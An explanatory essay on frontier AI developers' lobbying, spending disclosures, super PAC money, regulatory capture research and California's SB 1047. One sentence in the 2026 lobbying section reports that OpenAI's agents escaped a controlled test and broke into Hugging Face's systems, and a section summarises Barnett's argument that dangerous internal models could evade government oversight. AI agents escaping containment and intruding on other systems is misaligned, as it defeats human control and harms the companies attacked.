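# Lobbying, transparency and corporate conduct of frontier AI developers

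## How company influence, disclosure and conduct bear on the governance of AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google, whose DeepMind unit builds Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, the maker of Grok, founded by Elon Musk in 2023. Legislatures in the United States and Europe are still working out the rules for these models, and they get much of their information about them from the companies that sell them.

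Political activity is the most familiar way for a company to affect those rules. It includes lobbying, which is contact with officials or lawmakers meant to influence rules. Companies must report part of their lobbying by law. Political activity also includes election spending, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

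Disclosure covers what a company tells outsiders about its models. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when those capabilities appear. Developers write both documents themselves, and outsiders can seldom check them. One proposed check is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer.

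Conduct means how a company treats its staff, its critics and the public it has made promises to. It matters to governance partly because employees and critics may be the only people who can contradict a company's account of itself. An agreement that keeps a departing engineer quiet can also prevent a regulator from learning what she knows.

### What a federal lobbying report contains

US law places few limits on lobbying but requires lobbyists to disclose it. Straus (2015), in the Congressional Research Service report *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, links this choice to the constitutional right to petition the government, which registration and disclosure leave intact. Congress passed the Act in 1995 and tightened it in 2007. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register for any client that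 pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026).

Each registrant files a report within about 20 days of the end of every quarter. Under the section of the U.S. Code on *Reports by registered lobbyists*, the report must name the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted, and the specific issues they lobbied on in each general policy area, with bill numbers where practicable. A company that lobbies for itself must also give a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) illustrates what these reports disclose. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards,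 and its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

The law does not require lobbyists to report a position, so a company that fought a bill can file the same entry as one that helped to draft it. Some states do collect this information. According to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), Montana's reports show whether a lobbyist supported, opposed or wanted to change an official action, and Colorado requires clients to report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or only monitoring a bill.

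The federal report also gives one total for all issues, so it doesn't reveal how much of Anthropic's $2 million went on safety standards. The problem is worse for Google and Meta, whose totals also cover tax, antitrust and the rest of their business. Researchers can at least count the lobbyists. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2020. AI may have been a small part of the work for many of them, and the count doesn't show which side they were on.

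Much persuasion falls outside the legal definitions of lobbying. The U.S. Code defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered federal official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation, a federal programme or contract, or an appointment that the Senate must confirm. The definition excludes speeches, articles and anything a company puts out through the mass media. It also excludes testimony to Congress and comments in a public proceeding, though these leave a public record. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt too, and they may leave no public trace. That exemption could matter a good deal for AI, because an official who wants to know what a model can do will often ask its maker.

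Under the Act, a person who spends less than 20% of her time for a client on lobbying over three months is not a lobbyist. A chief executive who visits three senators in the spring may therefore not be listed as a lobbyist, although the company should include the cost of the visits in its lobbying total. When a trade association lobbies, the law treats the association, not its members, as the client. Straus describes a related practice, shadow lobbying, in which clients pay people to engage officials but those people never register.

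Federal disclosure also misses most lobbying of state governments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois on the liability of frontier developers for extreme disasters, but the companies' federal reports do not show which side either took. Appeals to the public can also go unreported. The Congressional Research Service (2007) explained that the federal duty to report arises only from direct contact with officials, which does not include advertisements urging viewers to call their senator.

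Companies may calculate their reported lobbying totals in two ways, which the law firm Wiley compared in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010). Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions and leaves out all state lobbying and all appeals to the public. Method C uses the tax code's definitions, which cover far fewer officials in the executive branch, but it requires companies to count spending on appeals to the public about federal legislation, as the firm notes in *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*. A large advertising campaign can therefore raise one company's reported total and leave another's unchanged, so comparing totals requires knowing which method each company used.

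### Companies, super PACs and nonprofits

Separate rules govern money for elections and issue campaigns, and they depend on who spends it. A company that lobbies must report twice a year what it, or a political committee it controls, gave to federal candidates, party committees and the fundraising committees of officeholders. The reports also cover money for presidential inaugurations and certain events that honour officials.

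A company may give a super PAC as much as it likes. The super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. If it pays for an advertisement for or against a candidate, it must also report which candidate and whether it supported or opposed them. Voters can therefore learn more about which side a super PAC took than about which side a lobbyist took. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, told Fortune that major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PAC operations for the 2026 midterm elections.

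Issue-advocacy nonprofits campaign mainly for policies. Many are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These groups file annual tax returns that show their income, spending and officers, but the public versions generally do not name their donors. A return for 2026 is not due until 2027, after the midterms. If one of these nonprofits gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but may not show who funded it.

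The Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group, defended such secrecy, arguing that donors to issue campaigns need anonymity to protect them from retaliation by officeholders. It cited a Texas prosecutor who subpoenaed a group's donor records after the group ran lobbying advertisements. The argument is strongest for private citizens with unpopular views. It seems weaker for a company with billions of dollars at stake in a pending bill, although the company may also have reason to fear an administration that buys its products and can restrict their sale.

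### Regulatory capture

None of this activity is improper in itself, and some of it is useful because companies know things about their models that officials need to know. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues distinguish ordinary influence from regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence on policymakers that causes a policy outcome against the public interest. This definition excludes a bad law that no company sought, and even intense lobbying for a bad law if it fails.

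Suppose a state bill would require developers to test new models for their ability to help with weapons. If a company's lobbyists persuade the committee to exempt models already in training, and one of these later gives a user help that the test would have exposed, that is capture. If the company's engineers instead show the committee that the proposed test measures the wrong thing, and the committee adopts a better and cheaper one, there is no capture, because the public is better off even though the company has influenced the law and saved money.

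The older and narrower idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that such rules work "primarily for its benefit" (cited in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In Stigler's model, established firms welcome strict rules, such as a licence requirement, because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. The gain goes to a few firms, which each have good reason to organise for it, while the cost is spread across so many consumers that none loses enough to fight back.

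Dickinson applies this to AI and argues that legislatures should mostly hold off and let courts use general law on fraud, contracts and injury. But under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, capture can mean too little regulation as well as too much. A firm that kills a useful safety rule has captured policy, as has a firm that obtains a needless licensing requirement. Passing fewer new laws guards against Stigler's problem but not against lobbying for fewer laws. So a company's position on a bill cannot settle whether the company is trying to capture policy. A company that supports a safety law may be trying to burden smaller rivals, or it may be helping to pass a good law.

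Both conditions are hard to establish. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in early 2024 and collected 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, so people who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether the outcome served the public. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that time. Causation is also hard to establish, because lobbying reports record contact and spending but not what the legislature would have done without them.

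Wei and colleagues also list the ways companies influence policy. Besides advocating directly, a company can offer officials donations or the prospect of a job, or benefit from its status and social ties. It can work through academics, think tanks and the press. It can also shape the information that policymakers have. This makes disclosure hard to separate from lobbying, because a company that decides what outsiders learn about its models has some control over the facts officials use to regulate it.

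### Recursive self-improvement and the stakes

That control would matter more if AI systems took over the work of building AI. AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves. If they did nearly all of it, the result could be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little or no human work. Each successor would be better at research than the system that built it, and might build the next one sooner. The gains could also shrink over time, for instance if improvements became harder to find faster than the systems got better at finding them.

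When developers replace their models sooner, outside knowledge of those models goes out of date sooner. A system card describes one model at one date. An outside audit that begins at a model's release and takes three months will describe the current model for nine months if the developer replaces it after a year, but for only one month if the developer replaces it after four.

The strongest systems would also exist inside companies first. A model that speeds up research is valuable to its maker even before its release, which encourages internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it). In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that if officials can't see what companies are developing, they might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model exists until after its release. He expects especially strong incentives to build models that automate research, since their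 danger may be less obvious than that of models that can do harm directly.

Lawmakers would also have less time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. At the low estimate, a developer could match a model just above that threshold in two years with a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. AI systems that do research could make the computing requirement fall faster, and restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective against them. Barnett recommends early action because he sees no reliable way for a government to tell that it has waited too long.

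Barnett expects the companies to gain political and economic power over the same period and to lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI systems. He classes company influence as reversible but rates the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right on both counts, much of the harm lobbying can do comes from delay, since a company would only have to hold off a rule until the model it was meant to cover existed.

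Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and his paper is more an argument about possible pathways than a measurement of them. Parts of the case do not need recursive self-improvement, since secret internal models and growing corporate power require only a profitable industry with weak reporting duties. The claims about ageing knowledge and scarce time depend on fast progress, and they weaken if a shortage of chips or slow experiments hold back AI-run research. People who accept the whole argument may favour pacing, the deliberate limiting of the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Barnett's transparency proposals are more modest: mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and, as a further option, resident inspectors like those of the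 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The opposing view is that talk of self-improvement is itself a means of influence, because officials who are convinced that a company's models may soon build their own successors will also think they need the company's advice, and perhaps rules that only large firms can afford. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a related charge when he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. The Washington Examiner covered the dispute in *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

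## Federal lobbying in Washington and the evidence on its effect

In 2023 OpenAI spent only $260,000 on lobbying in Washington and Anthropic only $280,000, TechCrunch reported in January 2025, using figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. By 2026 each company was spending several times its 2023 total every quarter. In the third quarter Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, while Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips developers use to train their models, reported $2.15 million, according to Infobae (2026).

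### Reported spending since 2023

Reported federal lobbying expenses, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |
| 2024 | 0.72 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| 2025 | 3.13 | just under 3 | 5 to 6 (accounts differ) |
| First quarter 2026 | 1.56 | 1.0 | unclear |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.97 | 1.2 | about 1.4 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 2.15 |

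Anthropic's figures from 2024 to early 2026 come from its filings, as listed by quarter in Legilist, a database of lobbying reports. In its official report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) put its expenses at $1,560,000, which matches the database. OpenAI's total for 2024 is also from TechCrunch, and its total for 2025 is from Issue One, as reported by Particle.news in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. For 2026, OpenAI's first-quarter figure is from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and both companies' second-quarter figures are from Quartz (2026).

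Google, Microsoft and Meta have spent at this level or above it for years, though not all of that money goes on AI. In the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic reported $1.01 million, Meta spent $5.8 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's total for 2025 was $26.29 million, more than eight times Anthropic's. But Anthropic has since caught up with Microsoft's usual level. According to a Verge review of filings, summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

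The gap in lobbying staff is similar. Fortune reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta had 86. Anthropic named seven of its own employees as lobbyists that quarter. One had worked for a member of the House until January 2026, and another had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Such moves are common in Washington, and interviewees told Wei and colleagues that many AI companies had hired lobbying firms with former congressional staff.

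Press totals for the same quarter can differ by more than a million dollars. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the three reported totals add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain the gap, because the lower figure is the sum of the totals as reported, whichever definition each company used. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. For example, Anthropic has paid one such firm, Aquia Group, since March 2023, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying. A company that files its own report should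 already have counted those fees, so adding them would count the money twice.

Nvidia's lead over Anthropic in the third quarter was only $40,000, or about 2%. Because the two accounting methods count different things, nobody can tell from these numbers which company did more lobbying.

Anthropic amended its report for the second quarter of 2025 from $910,000 to $920,000. Legilist shows both versions, so adding up every line for 2025 counts that quarter twice and gives $4.04 million instead of $3.13 million. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, describes OpenAI's $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 as nearly double its spending in the same period of 2022. The year should almost certainly be 2025, since OpenAI spent only $260,000 in all of 2023. That would put its spending in the first half of 2025 at a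 little over $1.1 million.

Nvidia's lobbying spending is the least certain. Issue One put its 2025 total at almost $5 million, while Infobae put it at $6 million. Infobae also reported $6.04 million for the first three quarters of 2026, which would mean that Nvidia spent about $2.5 million in the first quarter. But The Verge reported that the third quarter was the first in which Nvidia spent more than $2 million.

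### Lobbying as a share of revenue

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $16.25 billion a quarter, and $2.11 million of lobbying is about 0.013% of that. A year earlier, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in a quarter when its revenue was about $51 billion, or 0.011%.

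The share is a poor measure of influence because the cost of lobbying depends on salaries and fees, which do not rise with the value of the law at issue. For example, if a federal rule delayed Anthropic's next model by a month and the company lost 5% of that month's revenue, the loss would be about $270 million. A year of lobbying at the third-quarter rate costs $8.4 million, so it would pay for itself if it made the rule just over three percentage points less likely to pass.

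The share can also fall while a company lobbies more. Anthropic's lobbying spending doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but its annualised revenue grew roughly ninefold over about the same period, from around $7 billion in October 2025.

A company's lobbying budget may matter less than who else is talking to officials. Wei and colleagues cite a Public Citizen finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. An official who met every AI lobbyist would have heard mostly from industry, although companies often disagree with each other.

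Lobbying may also achieve less than people suppose. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if political favours are worth so much. One possible answer is that the money seldom changes the result. In the hypothetical delay above, a small effect would justify Anthropic's budget, but the example is not evidence that lobbying has that effect.

### The campaign for federal preemption

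The companies' most ambitious request in 2025 was for Washington to override state AI laws. That March, the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, which counted 781 AI-related state bills that year, proposed that companies voluntarily give the federal government access to their models in return for relief from state rules. Google asked the government to preempt state rules on the development of frontier models. It also opposed broad disclosure duties and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model, because developers often cannot see or control how customers use it.

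There is a reasonable case for federal preemption of state AI laws. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so one large state with strict rules could end up setting policy for the whole country, although only its own residents elect its legislature. Complying with 50 sets of reporting duties would also be harder for a start-up than for Google. The case is weaker on what would replace the state laws, since Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety and OpenAI was offering a voluntary arrangement in exchange for relief from mandatory rules.

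OpenAI also argued that preemption would help the United States stay ahead of China. This argument has been common for some time. People Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 said that companies regularly told policymakers that regulation could make the country lose an "AI arms race". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety oversight and dominating AI. He accepts that AI poses national security problems but argues that they call for stronger regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, likewise describes a swift campaign to portray AI rules as needless friction.

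The dispute depends partly on facts that neither side has established. A duty to publish a safety framework might take a few employees a few weeks, which would hardly affect a race with China, while a duty to wait months for a licence could affect it considerably. Most of the public argument treats the two as the same kind of burden.

In its submission that March, Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on advanced chips and greatly expand the electricity supply, but it did not ask for preemption.

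In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. He accepted that such a standard could later supersede state laws, but objected to removing the states' rules before there was a national one.

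Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The vote was a defeat for some of the largest lobbying operations in Washington, and it shows that spending and access can fail against organised opposition from states and their allies in Congress.

President Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and it told officials to prepare a recommendation for national legislation. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and companies must still obey them unless a court blocks them. *Big AI's Regulatory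 Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as "banning state-level AI regulations".

The order gave OpenAI and Google part of what they had requested nine months earlier. The companies may have persuaded the administration, or the administration may have already wanted fewer AI rules and welcomed their support. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule that matches one group's preferences doesn't by itself show regulatory capture.

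### What the companies lobbied on in 2026

PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that rules on new model releases had become a main subject of lobbying after the federal government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. Companies also wanted to shape policy on data centres and on whether developers may publish a model's parameters, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the companies were seeking government support for the industry as much as trying to deter regulation.

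In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and copyright. It contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, and the Small Business Administration. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had escaped a controlled test in July and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so it had an interest in how the government would test advanced models.

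OpenAI also sought antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between rivals because they might use it to fix prices or divide up a market, so a company's lawyers may be wary of letting engineers tell a competitor about a dangerous flaw. A narrow exemption could let developers warn each other sooner, but a broad one could also let the leading companies coordinate on prices or release dates in the name of safety. Whether OpenAI's request serves the public depends on the wording it proposed, which it did not have to include in its lobbying report.

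In its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic named more than a dozen bills, including several on military AI and on the effects of AI on jobs. It described each bill only with a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". It also lobbied on the terms under which the Pentagon buys and uses AI, and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In the third quarter it listed child safety provisions, export controls, an executive order that renamed AI "superintelligence" and a bill to make data centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use.

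Lobbying filings don't show which side a company took on an issue. For example, Nvidia and Anthropic both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, but their public positions conflict. Anthropic has supported tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back foreign competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed such limits, and in 2025 it mocked Anthropic's claims about smuggling.

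The lobbying filings can't support what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told reporters, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's $2.11 million includes work on export controls, which are a form of regulation. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that back AI rules in public are much less supportive in private, so a company's public statements may be a poor guide to what its lobbyists ask for.

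### Studies of influence and capture

Researchers have tried to get past these limits by interviewing people who watch the lobbying, analysing news coverage and reading what companies submit to regulators. These methods can reveal something about influence, but none has yet shown that AI companies captured a federal policy.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so they spoke with slightly more than 17 people. The participants included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They read each participant a definition of AI policy, showed them a table of ways industry might influence it, and asked which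 ones mattered most.

Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel at the time. Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of those three doubted that rules would be the barrier to entry, since a training run might cost a billion dollars.

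Most interviewees thought US policy had not yet been captured. This is useful evidence against the strongest claims of the period, and no interviewee was then employed by a model developer, so none had that reason to defend the industry. But the sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place when Anthropic was spending about $100,000 a quarter on lobbying, more than a year before the moratorium fight, so they can't be used to judge whether policy has been captured since.

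Birhane and colleagues looked for mechanisms of corporate capture in 100 news articles. They first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about technology. The list was based on earlier research and on discussions among seven experts, who met weekly for ten months to review reports of corporate influence. Pairs of annotators then checked the articles for these mechanisms. The experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

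The articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms, though eleven of the Reuters articles contained none. Articles often reported that companies disregarded existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreted them in disputed ways. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, while complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

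Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often companies lobby. The experts had collected articles because they concerned capture, which partly explains the higher figure. The Reuters figure may understate lobbying, since most of it takes place out of reporters' sight and a news agency will often cover a new law without covering the meetings behind it.

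The annotators also found the categories hard to apply. The two people labelling each article worked separately at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on shared labels through discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, but another team using the same list might well reach different labels and a different total.

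The study catalogues conduct that journalists have reported and that other researchers can investigate. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency may be right, but it rests more on their broader view of corporate power than on the 249 instances.

Public comments offer a more direct view of what companies tell the government. Federal agencies usually have to invite and consider comments before making a rule. Well-funded companies might overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match or check, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 40 federal dockets on AI, each the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They gathered 13,698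 comments, removed short ones and duplicates, and analysed the remaining 2,664.

Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations but more than private individuals. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, which included more civil society groups than businesses.

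This weakens the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with research. It does not show that industry as a whole brings less evidence, because Tran and colleagues counted trade associations separately, and these had 1.7 times as many citations as individual businesses. Companies may be leaving the legal and technical argument to their associations. Citation counts are also a rough measure of information, since a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still give an agency information no university could have.

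The method has other weaknesses. A language model extracted the citations, and roughly a fifth of what it extracted was wrong when the researchers checked it against comments they had marked by hand. They also excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so the results describe only the longer submissions.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments had any effect, partly because many of the dockets had not led to a rule. Research they cite on other subjects gives mixed results. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments largely to protect a rule from being overturned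 in court.

A stronger test of AI lobbying would follow specific requests through a decision. Researchers would compare the draft rule, each company's proposed changes and the final text, and check what officials were planning before the companies wrote to them. They would still need to judge whether the change was bad for the public. Private meetings would be the hardest to study, since lobbying reports do not record what was said in them.

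### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also affect regulation through how they describe their safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies an argument by the legal scholar Tim Wu to techniques that AI companies present as protecting the public. Wu argued in 2003 that software can reduce the burden a law places on a company. File-sharing networks did this by making copyright law harder to enforce.

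They describe two ways this can work. A company can use a technique to avoid an existing law, for example by encrypting messages so that it has no readable records to give investigators. It can also use a technique to influence future law. For example, a developer that designs its own safety tests becomes the authority on how to test models, and lawmakers may then accept voluntary testing instead of legal duties.

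Some examples concern the claim that the science of testing AI is too young for detailed rules. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had advised the federal government in 2023 to help mature "nascent" testing practices. Another example is Google's comment on the EU's draft AI Act, which argued that using privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult for companies to give regulators direct access to data.

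Yew and Judge argue that officials who consider only the protective purpose of the techniques will miss their effect on regulation. Encryption, for example, can protect a user's messages and also spare a company the cost of answering subpoenas. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. They base their argument on their reading of public statements and laws, and do not measure how often lawmakers were persuaded.

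The companies can also fairly reply that the science of testing was immature. Writing a poor test into law could have led developers to train models to pass it while more serious dangers went unexamined. But the same argument can delay regulation indefinitely if nobody specifies how mature the science must be, and companies that do much of the testing can keep saying it is not ready.

Amodei's 2025 proposal for a federal transparency standard partly answers this, because it would have put a legal duty on developers without waiting for the tests to improve. It would also have suited Anthropic, which already published much of the information the standard would require. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Even so, writing a voluntary practice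 into law means a company can no longer abandon it without risking a penalty.

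## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the state laws that followed

Lobbying over state bills on frontier AI is better documented than federal lobbying, because companies wrote public letters about the bills and legislatures published successive drafts. California's record is the longest. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take care to prevent disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their precautions. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

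### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

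Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and follow it. The developer's central duty would have been to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the standard courts use in ordinary negligence cases, where they ask what a sensible person would have done. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it except for training, testing and legal compliance.

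The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit starting in 2026 and a report to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of a safety incident. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

For a first offence, a developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a repeat, up to 30%, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The fines applied if the model injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that was careless but had not yet caused serious harm would mainly have faced a court order to change its conduct, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

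### The companies' letters and the veto

Industry pressure changed the bill before it passed, though not every change weakened it. An earlier version would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding independent audits from 2028, and the final text brought them forward to 2026.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company wanted the bill to drop the proposed regulator and to punish developers whose poor precautions led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce precautions in advance. In August the legislature removed the regulator, called the Frontier Model Division. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* attributes this and other amendments to pushback from the technology industry. The legislature also limited the Attorney General's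 power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, saying it supported federal regulation that addressed the risks of AI and kept the United States in the lead. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that a state law would slow innovation and harm national security and American competitiveness, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This was only a partial answer, because a company can accept every provision of a bill and still think that Congress should pass it. But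 Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so opposing a state law on this ground meant having no law for the time being.

Google and Meta also wrote against the bill. Meta's main concern was open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else had modified for less than $10 million. Meta argued that this would discourage companies from releasing open models. The objection had some merit, because a developer can't monitor a copy on somebody else's computer. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care still extended to modified copies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, publicly supported the bill.

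Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

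Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's veto message criticized the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. He also said that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that companies now faced no binding restrictions.

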